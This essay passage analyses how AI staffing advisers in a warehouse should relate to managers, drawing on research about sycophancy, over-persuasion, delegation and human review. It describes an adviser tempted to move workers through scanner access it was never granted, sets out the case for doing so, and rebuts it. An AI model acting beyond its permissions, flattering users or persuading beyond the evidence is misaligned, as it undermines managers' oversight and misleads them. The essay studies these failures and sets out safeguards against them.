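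Neither document can establish who has the right to decide on the staffing move. Anthropic uses the phrase "within their own life and purview", and a shift manager's employer defines her purview. If head office instructs the adviser that managers may not refuse moves of one person, that instruction will usually take priority over the manager's objection under Anthropic's ordering. The company should therefore write down which decisions belong to her so that the adviser does not have to guess.

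Anthropic's default is that Claude should never psychologically manipulate users against their own interests, even if the business deploying it wants it to, and it gives false urgency as an example. A company that wants managers to follow Claude's proposals more often can properly ask it to explain them better, but not to invent a deadline that pushes a manager into a decision she would later have to answer for.

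These are statements of intent, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect them. They also apply only to the developers' own models. The agents in Amazon's two papers run on adapted versions of Qwen and GLM, model families that anyone can download, so neither document applies to them. A company that adapts such a model has to write its own rules and test whether the model follows them.

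### Arguing too well and agreeing too easily

Two failures deserve particular attention in those tests, because a manager is unlikely to notice either from inside a conversation.

An AI adviser should avoid persuading people of more than the evidence supports. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Because current models can persuade people more effectively than skilled humans can, a manager's agreement is weak evidence that an AI's advice was good. The study doesn't show that the systems' arguments were unsound, and asking for donations differs from proposing a staffing change.

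An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 language models in political conversations with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

A company could produce the same effect by accident if it tuned its adviser to get people to follow its advice more often. Suppose 80 of 100 proposals are right, and the manager accepts 60% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. A more persuasive adviser raises both rates to 80%.

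| | Right proposals accepted | Wrong proposals accepted | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 40% |
| After | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 20% |

Adherence has risen by a third while the catch rate has halved. Developers should reward the adviser for forecasts that come true and recommendations that help, and should not train it on whether people accept its proposals. Before adopting a new style of message, they should check that it raises acceptance of right proposals more than of wrong ones.

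The opposite failure is agreeing with a mistaken user, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that five AI assistants often abandoned correct answers when a user merely questioned them. Training on human ratings was part of the cause, because people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that matched their views over a correct one.

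Newer models have had the same problem. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model too flattering. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants rated the agreeable answers as better and trusted them more. Many of the questions were about personal conflicts, so the 50% figure may not apply to staffing.

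Suppose the manager types "Sorting's fine, the queue's nearly gone" while the scanners show 420 parcels. A sycophantic adviser would agree and withdraw the proposal. The manager would then believe that the data supported her, and the log would record that the system agreed with her refusal. A better reply would accept her decision without endorsing her reason: "I'll leave three in packing. The scanners still show 420 parcels at sorting, so one of us may have an outdated count."

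But an adviser that never changed its answer would waste her local knowledge. A tester can distinguish stubbornness from sycophancy by running the same situation several times with different replies from the manager:

| The manager's reply | What the adviser should do |
|---|---|
| "I don't think so." | Keep its estimate and accept her decision |
| "I've run this floor for 15 years." | Keep its estimate and accept her decision |
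| "Scanner 3 is counting every parcel twice." | Recalculate, and note that the new figure depends on her report |
| "The lorry's here early." | Recalculate, and check the dock record if it can |

The forecast shouldn't change after the first two replies, because they contain no new fact about tonight's queue. If it does, the adviser is responding to her displeasure or her status. The last two replies describe what she can see, and the adviser should use that information to change its forecast.

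### A warning that nobody answers

At 18:06 the adviser forecasts that sorting will jam at 18:10 unless three packers move to sorting. The manager hasn't answered. The adviser is only allowed to recommend, but suppose that, through an oversight, it can also reach the program that directs workers' scanners. Should it move the packers itself?

The argument for acting has three premises. First, the forecast is probably right, since nine in ten such forecasts have been. Second, delay is harmful, because the packers need four minutes to walk over and log in, and a blockage can spread. Kujanpää and colleagues report that failures on Amazon's docks cascade from one subsystem to the next within minutes. Third, the manager would agree if she saw the message, since she usually accepts such proposals. The adviser would only be doing what she wants a little sooner, and she could send the packers back.

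The financial case for acting looks strong. If a jam costs $300 and the move costs $150 in lost packing, acting on a forecast that is 90% likely to be right gains $120 on average (0.9 × $300 − $150).

The first objection is that the adviser may be wrong in ways it can't detect. One data source that Kujanpää and colleagues used changed format without warning, so that 75% arrived as 0.75. A separate monitoring program caught the change because the values had shifted. An adviser that calculates both its forecast and its confidence from the same faulty data has no reason to become less confident.

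Faults like this can be rare among forecasts but common among alarms. Suppose the adviser makes 1,000 forecasts in a month. In 20 cases a jam is coming, and in 10 others a data fault looks exactly like one. Faults affect 1% of forecasts but account for a third of the alarms. The 90% record may come from months when the data were sound.

The manager's silence is also evidence that an alarm may be false. She may be busy, but she may also have glanced at sorting, seen an empty belt and carried on. Suppose she leaves four real alarms (20%) and six false ones (60%) unanswered. If the adviser acted on all ten, it would prevent four jams, saving a total of $1,200, but spend $1,500 on moves, for a net loss of $300. This undermines the third premise, because although she usually agrees when she answers, the alarms she leaves unanswered are more likely to be false.

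Still, these figures aren't enough to settle the matter. If a jam cost $600, acting on all ten alarms would gain $900 even though most were false. Delay may also cost less than assumed, because packers who leave two minutes late can still start clearing the queue two minutes after it forms. Somebody has to weigh these costs, and the dispute is about whether the adviser may do so on its own authority at 18:06.

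The second objection applies even when the calculation favours acting. A limit that gives way whenever the adviser is confident enough does not protect the company from confident mistakes, which are the ones it most needs protection from. The limit would hold only when the adviser already had doubts and might have waited anyway. For the same reason, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine human oversight of AI even when Claude is confident in its reasoning, though the dangers Anthropic has in mind are far greater than a jam in sorting.

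A good deputy manager might move the packers and explain later, but he could look at the sorting area first and would answer for the result. His mistake would also stay in one building. If the same AI adviser runs in 100 warehouses and a data source changes format, it could move the wrong people in all of them within minutes.

Restraint has a price, which in the example is four preventable jams a month. The adviser can reduce that price without exceeding its permissions, provided the company has decided in advance whom it may contact:

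| Time | What the adviser does |
|---|---|
| 18:06 | Sends the manager the forecast, the proposed move and the time by which packers need to leave |
| 18:07 | Alerts a named deputy who has the authority to move people, and states that the manager hasn't answered |
| 18:08 | Tells the head of sorting to expect a queue, so that he can prepare with the people he has |
| 18:10 | Updates the forecast and withdraws the proposal if it is too late to help |
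| Afterwards | Records "no answer", who received each alert and whether sorting jammed |

The message to the deputy should include what the adviser can't see, because the deputy may be able to check it in seconds: "Sorting is likely to jam at 18:10. I proposed moving three people from packing. Scanner 3 is offline, so please look at the queue." The adviser shouldn't write to the packers themselves, and if the deputy doesn't answer either, it should leave everyone where they are.

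An adviser should respond faster when people are in danger. By default, Anthropic wants Claude to always refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, whatever the business has instructed. A warehouse adviser should likewise alert everyone on its emergency list at once. Emergency switches and fixed safety circuits should stop a conveyor that has caught someone's sleeve, without depending on a language model or on a manager reading her messages.

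The company may find from the log that real warnings still go unanswered at the same hour every evening. It could then put a second person on duty, or consider letting the system take the one action those warnings call for. If the argument for letting it act is sound, it will still be sound at a quiet time, when people who know the floor can test it against the log and set limits.

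## Deciding which decisions the system may carry out itself

Suppose tests show that the staffing tool's proposals are right 95% of the time and the building ships more parcels on shifts when managers carry out every safe proposal than when they choose for themselves. The company might reasonably ask why a manager still has to approve each move and cross the floor to arrange it.

### The case for letting the tool act

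If the tool's plans are more accurate than the manager's, the company wants people to follow the tool's plans more often.

It also assumes that her review doesn't improve those plans. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis supports this. When the AI was better than the people working with it, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers one explanation, which is that people may treat an AI's advice as independent of what they already know, even when both come from the same information. A manager who reads a high parcel count on her screen, then sees a forecast based on that count, may think she has two reasons to expect a jam when she has only one. In the paper's mathematical model, a sufficiently accurate AI does better alone than with a person who makes this mistake. A person who combined the information perfectly would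 always add something, however accurate the AI became.

Another premise is that review takes time, and a lull in packing may end before the manager answers. The last is that a wrong move costs the same whether she or the software makes it, since three packers stand idle in sorting either way. If all of this is true, the company loses money every time it asks her.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) sets out a similar comparison for detecting faults in equipment. Its method chooses between the person and the automation by calculating which has the better expected result, given how often each misses faults and raises false alarms, the losses from each kind of mistake, and the gains from being right. The logic is sound, but a company can easily use the wrong numbers.

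### Whose record is it?

The log of past moves may make the tool look safer than it is, because managers rejected some of its wrong proposals before anyone carried them out. Suppose the tool makes 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are wrong. The manager rejects 20 of the wrong ones and 95 of the right ones. Of the 885 that are carried out, 30, or 3.4%, are wrong. If the tool had acted alone, 50 of its 1,000 moves, or 5%, would have been wrong. The manager may also have improved some of the moves she accepted, for example by choosing three packers who know how to sort.

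In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for common long-term conditions. In the opening phase, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy, according to Healthesystems. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that, in the state's five-month results, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before deciding on the other 9%.

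Without the physicians, the system would have sent out that 9% too, about 6.5% of all requests. Many of those renewals might have been harmless, because a physician may want a test result even when the prescription is right. But if no patient is harmed during this phase, the physicians' review will be part of the reason.

The company can answer this objection by scoring everything the tool proposed, including what managers rejected, using the lotteries and time blocks described earlier. This works if the tool will make the same kinds of decision when it acts as it did when it advised. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) points out that handing decisions to an agent can change which decisions arise. The staffing tool could make 160 small changes in a shift. No manager would have carried out so many, so the log has no evidence of how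 that many changes would affect the building. The company should therefore limit the tool to the kinds of move it has tested, and to about the same number of them.

Evidence is even weaker when it comes from a different task. Doctronic told Utah's regulators that its system had matched physicians in 99.2% of cases, but *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the comparison used 500 urgent care cases, not prescription renewals.

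### Rare losses and shared faults

The average result of a trial can look good because the trial missed a rare, large loss. Suppose 999 moves in 1,000 gain $10 each and the other loses $50,000. The average move loses about $40, but a company that tries 300 moves has a 74% chance of seeing only gains.

In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) proves a related point about software that reads invoices and bank statements: whenever a score averages two or more qualities, one system can score higher overall than another while doing worse on the quality that matters most. For example, software may read nearly every word correctly and still turn a payment of 1,250.00 into 12,500.00. Lonkar proposes setting a separate maximum for each kind of critical error and using the average only to rank systems that stay below all of them.

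The warehouse could similarly limit how often the tool leaves an area without a trained first-aider, however many parcels it ships. The roster lists who has the training, so ordinary code can do better than a statistical limit and block every move that would take an area's last first-aider away.

A fault that repeats at every site does more damage than local faults that occur at the same rate. Suppose each of 100 warehouses has one disastrous evening in 100. If the causes are local, about one warehouse fails each evening, and its neighbours can take some of its parcels. If the cause is a fault in software they all use, every warehouse may fail on the same evening, and none will have room for another's parcels.

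The company can respond by capping how many people the software may move in an hour and by giving each site a switch that turns off the software's authority to move them. Human review may not be an adequate substitute for these limits, because a hundred managers with six seconds per proposal may all accept the same mistake unless some of them check the work floor.

### When conditions change

A tool that performed well in spring may fail during the December rush, after a new conveyor is installed, or after the vendor updates the model. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warns that once an organisation has accepted an AI tool, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it first received.

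One answer is to make the authority depend on recent evidence. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, simulated an organisation that blends an AI's recommendation with that of a method it has already validated:

action taken = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × validated method's recommendation.

The weight α falls when evidence about the AI gets worse, but Dixon deliberately kept the AI's reported confidence from affecting it. In simulated financial markets, Dixon compared this approach with five simpler rules. It scored best when the AI was unstable, improving or consistently good. When the AI was consistently poor, a rule that quickly fell back on the validated method did slightly better. A rule with a fixed weight came last overall.

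These results favour the adaptive approach partly because Dixon scored all the rules by the goal that approach was designed to pursue. They also give little indication of how fast a warehouse would notice a problem. But the company can easily apply the idea without the mathematics, by granting authority to a particular software version under particular conditions and returning the tool to giving advice when either changes.

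### When the goals differ

The tool may pursue its own target very well and still make choices the company would not. Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with a box that is equally likely to contain a loss of 5, a gain of 3 or a gain of 8. Alice does best by always opening it, for an average gain of 2. Bob has better information because he can rule out one of the values before he decides. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, letting him choose would raise her average gain to about 2.33.

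But Bob's payoff is 4 higher than Alice's half the time and 3 lower the other half. He therefore opens some boxes that she would leave shut with the same information, and leaves shut some that she would open. When he decides, she gains only about 1.92 on average, so she should choose for herself even though he knows more.

Herrmann and colleagues prove that a person can trust an agent with every possible decision only if she would agree with its preferences between any two actions after learning exactly what it believed and wanted. Trusting it with one kind of decision requires much less, because their disagreements may not matter for those decisions. The model assumes that both the person and the agent consistently maximise expected value. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that real AI systems may not, but argue that this makes broad delegation harder to justify.

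If the staffing tool counts only parcels while the company also cares about injuries, the difference matters a great deal when the tool chooses who lifts heavy parcels, but hardly at all when it moves people between two stations that handle light ones. The company can let the tool make those moves itself without waiting until its goals are right for assigning heavy lifting.

### A rule for one class of decisions

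The company can still give the tool some authority, but these objections are reasons to consider each class of decisions separately, such as moving up to three packers to sorting when no lorry leaves within the hour. For each class, the company needs six numbers, all measured against its own goals, not the tool's. The values below are invented.

| Symbol | What it stands for | Example |
|---|---|---|
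| p | Chance that the advice is wrong | 0.05 |
| d | The manager's catch rate | 0.4 |
| L | Loss from carrying out wrong advice | $400 |
| c | Cost of review and delay | $2 |
| f | Chance that she rejects right advice | 0.1 |
| G | Loss from rejecting right advice | $40 |

If the tool acts alone, the expected loss per decision is p × L. If the manager reviews the decision, she prevents a share d of that loss, but the company pays c and sometimes loses the benefit of good advice. Review therefore pays when

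p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × G.

In the example, the left side is 0.05 × 0.4 × $400 = $8. The right side is $2 + 0.95 × 0.1 × $40 = $5.80. Review saves the company $2.20 per decision, so the tool should still require human approval.

If rushing halves the manager's catch rate to 0.2, the left side falls to $4 and review loses the company $1.80 per decision. The company then has to give her more time or stop asking her to review. With the other numbers unchanged, review pays only if she catches at least 29% of the wrong proposals.

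A better tool can also make review wasteful. At the original catch rate of 0.4, review costs more than it saves once the tool is wrong less than about 3.7% of the time. For a perfect reviewer, who catches every mistake and never rejects good advice, that threshold would be c/L, or 0.5%. This simpler threshold is standard in *cost-loss* models such as the one in *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026). A company that used it here would keep paying the manager $2 per review at error rates between 0.5% and 3.7%, where her reviews save less than that on average.

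The cost of review depends on what else she has to do. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer's time as a queue, in which each extra minute spent checking one piece of work delays everything behind it. If that delay raises c from $2 to $5 at busy times, the right side of the inequality becomes $8.80, and review is no longer worthwhile even at a catch rate of 0.4. So the same kind of move might be worth reviewing at ten in the morning but not at seven in the evening.

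### Choosing what to review when time is short

It may seem sensible for a busy manager to check the proposals most likely to be wrong. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the order should also depend on whether a person can correct the mistake, how much harm it would do and how much the check costs. For example, compare these two classes of proposal, with a loss of $400 for each mistake:

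| | Chance of error | Catch rate | Loss prevented per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals based on a forecast she can't check | 20% | 5% | $4 |
| Proposals that depend on conditions at the dock | 5% | 40% | $8 |

The forecasts are four times as likely to be wrong as the dock proposals, but reviewing the dock proposals prevents twice as much loss. Asking the manager to approve the forecasts adds little protection, so the company should improve the data or postpone action instead.

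The evidence for this ranking is still thin. In the test reported in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, ranking by risk alone did almost as well on one measure when reviewers could check 20% of the answers. The advantage on another measure depended on the researchers' assumptions about which errors people could correct. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) gives the matching rule for a fixed number of reviews, which is to start with the cases where review would save the most and continue until the reviews are used up or another review would save nothing.

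### How one rare loss reverses the result

The hurried manager has a catch rate of 0.2, and 50 out of 1,000 proposals are wrong. If 49 of those cost $400 each but one costs $50,000 because it sends away the only person on duty trained to deal with a chemical spill, the average loss from a wrong action rises from $400 to $1,392. The left side of the rule becomes 0.05 × 0.2 × $1,392, or about $13.90, so the expected savings from review now easily exceed its cost.

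This assumes that she catches the dangerous proposal as often as the ordinary ones. If she never notices it, review prevents only about $3.90 of loss per decision and still isn't worth its cost. But the loss from it is so large that review would be worth its cost if she caught it only about one time in 25.

A fixed rule against moving the last person with spill training would be better than either. It stops every such move as long as the training records are correct, and it takes none of her time. With that rule in place, the hurried review is again not worth doing, and the company can let the tool make the remaining moves.

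High-stakes decisions therefore need a check that works, which may be a line of code rather than human approval. But people can write code to block only the disasters they have thought of. If a class of decisions could go badly wrong in ways nobody has listed, a manager who can see the floor may be the only protection, and how much she would help is hard to estimate in advance.

### What the rule leaves out

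The rule counts only what happens to the decision under review. A manager's refusals also help the company improve the tool, and making decisions keeps her in practice. If the company values these benefits at $2 per decision, the left side of the rule in the hurried example rises from $4 to $6, just enough to justify review.

The company may be able to get most of these benefits without having the manager review every move. The manager could review one move in ten, chosen at random, and plan some shifts without the tool. Nine moves in ten would then go ahead without delay.

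If the tool moves workers by itself and somebody gets hurt, the workers need to know who is accountable. According to TechTarget, Mello criticised Utah's agreement because it was unclear about Doctronic's accountability if prescribing errors injured patients. Keeping a manager in the process doesn't solve this if she has no time to judge the proposals, because she then takes the blame for decisions she didn't really make. For each class of decisions it hands over, the company should name a person who can withdraw the tool's authority and who answers for its results.

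### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the tool makes 300 moves on trial and none fails. This doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, a run of 300 successes would still happen about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At 95% confidence, the company can therefore rule out only rates above about 1%. For n independent cases without a failure, the highest rate that remains plausible is

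1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

Whether a 1% failure rate is low enough depends on how much a failure costs. If a failure costs $400, the average loss is $4 per move. If it costs $50,000, the average loss is $500 per move, and 300 successes are far too few to justify letting the system act on its own.

| Highest failure rate the company will accept | Independent cases needed without a failure |
|---|---|
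| 1% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 |

At 20 moves a day, the last row would take more than four years, and the software and the building would change in that time. Herrmann and colleagues also observe that learning by trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. Where a failure would be very expensive, the company has to rely on fixed blocks or keep a person in charge.

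The cases must also be independent. Lonkar warns that related documents, such as invoices from one supplier, can make a test look more conclusive than it is. If the 300 moves come from 30 shifts of ten moves each, and a bad forecast spoils every move on a shift, the company has only 30 independent cases. Even if all 30 shifts are clean, up to 9.5% of shifts could still fail.

Someone also has to look for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends that when a study reports no harm, reviewers ask how thoroughly it was looked for. If the warehouse's checks detect only half of bad moves, 300 apparent successes are consistent with a failure rate of about 2%.

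The Utah pilot shows why the company has to count reviewed cases separately for each class. According to Becker's Hospital Review, physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication before the system handles that class alone. Even if all 250 were right, the failure rate for the class could be as high as about 1.2%. But *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), by legal scholars, describes a review of the first 250 patients and puts the number of drugs at 192. If those patients were spread evenly, each drug would have only one or two, which is almost no evidence about any one drug.

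### Sorting five warehouse decisions

Until a company has reliable numbers for the rule, it can roughly sort decisions by how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and how much local knowledge the decision needs.

| Decision | Stakes | Can someone undo it? | Local knowledge needed | Who should carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose which of two conveyor lanes takes the next parcels | Seconds of delay | Yes, at once | Almost none | The system |
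| Move one packer to sorting, leaving at least eight in packing | Minutes of one person's work | Yes, after a short walk | A little, such as whether he is halfway through a pallet | The system, within fixed limits, if its record supports this |
| Send three packers to sorting just before a lorry leaves | Parcels that miss the lorry | Only until it leaves | A lot, including what is happening at the dock | The manager, with the system's advice |
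| Send ten people home early | Their pay and the evening's capacity | Hardly, once they have left | A lot, including their circumstances | The manager, after the system has challenged her plan |
| Restart a conveyor after a jam | Possible serious injury | No | Essential, because somebody's hand may be inside | A trained person at the conveyor |

In the fourth row, the system raises objections to the manager's plan instead of acting or recommending. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) sorts tasks by risk and complexity and assigns AI an autonomous, assistive or adversarial role. In the adversarial role, the system could point out that 900 parcels are due after the ten people leave. The manager would have to consider the objection, but she wouldn't have a plan from the system to accept.

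The second row shows why limiting the size of each move isn't enough. If packing has 11 people and the tool sends one to sorting every three minutes, packing will be empty in about half an hour, even though each move is small. There also have to be limits on the result, such as the eight people who must remain in packing, and on the total number of moves in an hour.

People may also disagree about which row a decision belongs in. Utah's regulators treated prescription renewals as repetitive work that was safe to delegate, and the pilot excludes pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injectables. The state's Medical Licensing Board asked for the pilot to be suspended, arguing that a clinician must reassess the patient and check for side effects and new drug interactions before renewing a prescription. People at a warehouse may similarly disagree about whether moving one packer is routine. The company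 should include managers and packers in that discussion before it writes the limits, because they know which checks people make without recording them.

### What people want to hand over

People tend to want AI to help with more decisions than they want to hand over completely. Between April and July 2026, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. Each considered nine tasks and said how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do everything. They chose "the entire amount" in 15.0% of answers and "none" in 16.0%. They wanted to hand over everything in 11.1% of answers about workplace tasks, compared with 25.3% of answers about communication tasks.

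On a five-point scale, respondents rated their trust in an AI working alone at 3.02 on average, a human worker at 3.41 and a human working with an AI at 3.43. The team's tiny lead over the human alone doesn't show that people trust any process with a person in it, because respondents were imagining teams and had no evidence of how well a real one performed.

The respondents open to some automation also described how they wanted it to work. In about 48% of usable answers, they wanted the AI to carry out a task or produce the finished result, and in 66% they wanted it to help or work alongside them. Many asked for both. They explicitly asked to keep review, approval or the final decision in only 8.8% of answers, although others may have taken that for granted.

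These preferences can help a company predict where managers will object, but not which decisions the tool would make well. The survey respondents were also considering whether to hand over their own tasks, whereas the packers, like Alibaba's pickers, already have somebody else deciding for them. The company should ask the packers before it gives the tool authority to move them, because some may want a person they can argue with.

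## Moving from advice to action in stages

Suppose the figures support letting the staffing tool move one packer at a time between packing and sorting. The company can grant that authority gradually and take some of it back if moves start to go wrong. Five stages lie between a tool that only recommends and one that handles these moves with little supervision.

| Stage | What the manager still controls | Failure that becomes more likely | Evidence for moving on | Reason to go back |
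|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each move | Whether each move happens | She approves out of habit, without seeing the floor | Few proposals are wrong, and her refusals prevent little harm | Moves go wrong more often than when she arranged them herself |
| Approve in batches | The plan for the next half hour, and any move she strikes out | A bad move hides among good ones | The moves she leaves in rarely go wrong | Mistakes get through that she used to catch one at a time |
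| Act unless vetoed in time | Whether to stop a move, if she sees it | A busy manager's silence counts as consent | Unanswered moves turn out as well as those she looked at | Unanswered moves turn out worse |
| Act within limits and report | The limits, the stop switch and whether to reverse a move | Small moves add up, and nobody reads the reports | Spot checks find few bad moves, and alerts flag nearly all of them | The error rate rises or the tool breaks a limit |
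| Act and report exceptions | What counts as an exception | A fault that nobody anticipated goes unnoticed | None, as this is the last stage | Spot checks find bad moves that no alert flagged |

On the ten-level scale described earlier, approving each move is level 5, a veto window is level 6, and the last two stages are roughly levels 7 and 9.

The step from advice to approval is larger than it looks. The manager no longer has to visit packing to arrange the move, so her check on the tool's proposals is weaker, even if the proposals are as good as before.

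Batch approval saves time, but if 5% of moves are wrong, a batch of ten contains at least one wrong move about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The manager therefore needs to be able to reject individual moves. If she can only accept or refuse the whole batch and one move is wrong, she has to either let it through or lose the nine good ones.

With a veto window, a proposal goes ahead unless she rejects it in time. In the shift log described earlier, she left 800 of 1,200 proposals unanswered. If she vetoed only the proposals she had refused in that log, those 800 would have gone ahead, adding 640 right moves and 160 wrong ones. The change would be worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong move is less than four times the benefit of a right one.

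The veto window also reduces the benefit. In the earlier example of a 20-minute lull, a five-minute window would cut the gain from 12 minutes of work to seven. A shorter window preserves more of the gain but gives the manager less time to object. The window should run only while someone who can veto the proposal is signed in. If the manager is on her break, the proposal should go to a deputy or lapse.

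The company should check how well its alerts work before it stops reporting every move. It can examine a random sample of moves and count how many of the bad ones the alerts flagged. If the sample contains 40 bad moves and the alerts flagged 30, a quarter of the bad moves would have gone unseen.

### When operators widen the system's authority

A company could let each manager decide how quickly to move through these stages. Some of the best evidence on how people use that freedom comes from software development. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use Claude Code, a language-model agent that writes and runs code. By default, users approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. In the table, a "turn" lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

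| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users approve fewer individual actions and instead watch the agent, stepping in when necessary. The approvals they gave up may have provided little oversight. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of permission requests, and constant clicking makes them stop paying close attention.

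Interruptions are still rare, however. Experienced users interrupt only 9 turns in 100, and The Decoder stressed in its report on the study that they don't intervene much more often than new users. The average rates of automatic approval and interruption rise together, but that doesn't prove that the same people do both.

The interruption rates also don't show how many of the agent's mistakes users caught. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Those results are encouraging, but Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

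A warehouse has reason to be cautious about these figures. They come from one company's product, which requires approval by default, so some users may have taken a while to choose the setting they preferred. People who disliked the agent may also have left before their 750th session. Programmers can test code before they release it, but a manager can't test in advance whether packing will need its third person at seven o'clock. Anthropic acknowledges that the shift may be slower, or take another form, where checking the work requires as much expertise as doing it. When a manager trusts the tool too much, the packers, rather than the manager, make the pointless trips.

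Experience doesn't always lead people to delegate more. In the pricing game described earlier, participants became less willing to delegate as they played. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, people who had already used AI for a task wanted more of that task automated, but they may have tried AI because they already liked the idea of automating it.

The staffing tool could stop to ask for help, as the coding agent sometimes does. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments. A staffing tool could instead follow a fixed rule to ask for approval whenever a scanner is offline or the forecast is unusually uncertain.

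The company should use the evidence to set the most advanced stage allowed for each kind of move, then let managers choose that stage or any earlier one. A new manager could approve every move for her first few months, even if her colleagues no longer do.

### When the organisation restricts overrides

Amazon's planners favoured the opposite route, which gives the tool authority by taking away managers' right to refuse.

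Enforcement makes execution consistent, which matters when carrying out only part of a plan would do harm. It also prevents one manager from keeping spare staff while another area falls behind. Results are easier to interpret because partly followed advice can't explain a bad evening, but the company still needs some evenings without enforcement for comparison.

The main drawback is the loss of local knowledge. If a lorry breaks down and the manager can't keep her packers, the tool carries out a plan she knows is wrong, and the log shows perfect adherence.

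A manager may find a way around the tool. If it can't move people who are in training, she can keep three packers by recording them as trainees, and every later plan that uses the roster will then be wrong. The company may see the false records as proof that managers need stricter control, although the existing control gave them a reason to falsify them.

Under enforcement, a manager can also take the blame when a move she couldn't stop makes a lorry leave without its parcels. A company that removes her right to refuse should hold the person who set the rules responsible for the results. It should also let her stop any unsafe move.

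### What Zalando's managers added

The case for restricting overrides depends on what they are worth. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two field experiments that measured this at the online fashion retailer Zalando, where three of the four authors worked.

Zalando already allows software to set discounts. Each week, a machine-learning model forecasts demand for every product in each country at 15 discount levels. An optimisation program then sets a discount between 0% and 70%, within limits on how much the price can change in a week. Category managers, who specialise in a narrow range such as men's outdoor sportswear, can propose a larger discount. Pricing managers approve these proposals in batches that can contain thousands of products, checking only whether the overall level of discounts suits the country. Category managers' interventions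 accounted for about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

The researchers ranked managers' interventions by comparing the predicted profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the algorithm's price. They then ran two experiments that blocked the interventions on randomly chosen groups of products. The first covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days, and the second about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days.

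| Interventions blocked | Effect of blocking on profit from the affected products |
|---|---|
| First experiment: the half predicted to do worse | +237% |
| Second experiment: all | −13% (not clearly different from zero) |
| Second experiment: the half predicted to do worse | +11% (not clearly different from zero) |
| Second experiment: the half predicted to do better | −32% |

The 237% gain is less impressive than it looks. Without the block, some products in the first experiment would have made a profit and others a loss, so the total profit used for comparison was probably small. When the second experiment blocked the same kind of intervention, the gain was only 11%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −9% to +30%. Blocking all interventions also cut sales of the affected products by 39%, and two weeks is too short to show what happened to the unsold stock.

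The better half of the managers' interventions made money, and Zalando would have lost them if it had enforced every price its algorithm set. Huelden and colleagues recommend blocking only the interventions predicted to do badly. They suggest that many of the bad ones failed because managers chose the same discount for every country, while the algorithm could set a different one for each. The good ones may have succeeded because managers knew enough about fashion trends to go beyond the algorithm's safety limits.

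A warehouse could have its tool estimate how much each refusal will reduce the number of parcels handled, then use the override lottery to check whether the refusals it rates as worst do the most harm. However, the tool might also give a bad rating to a refusal based on information it lacks, such as a lorry breakdown. Even if the ratings prove accurate on average, the tool should request a reason for a badly rated refusal before anyone considers blocking it.

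### Acting when a warning would come too late

The US Air Force lets software take control of a fighter aircraft, but only for a few seconds. The rule-based Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) prevents a disoriented or unconscious pilot from flying into the ground. It levels the wings, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot.

Earlier systems only gave warnings. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains why these were not enough: frequent false alarms reduced pilots' trust, pilots could misread a warning or choose the wrong manoeuvre, and an unconscious pilot couldn't respond at all. The original TCAS, by contrast, could rely on a crew able to follow its advice.

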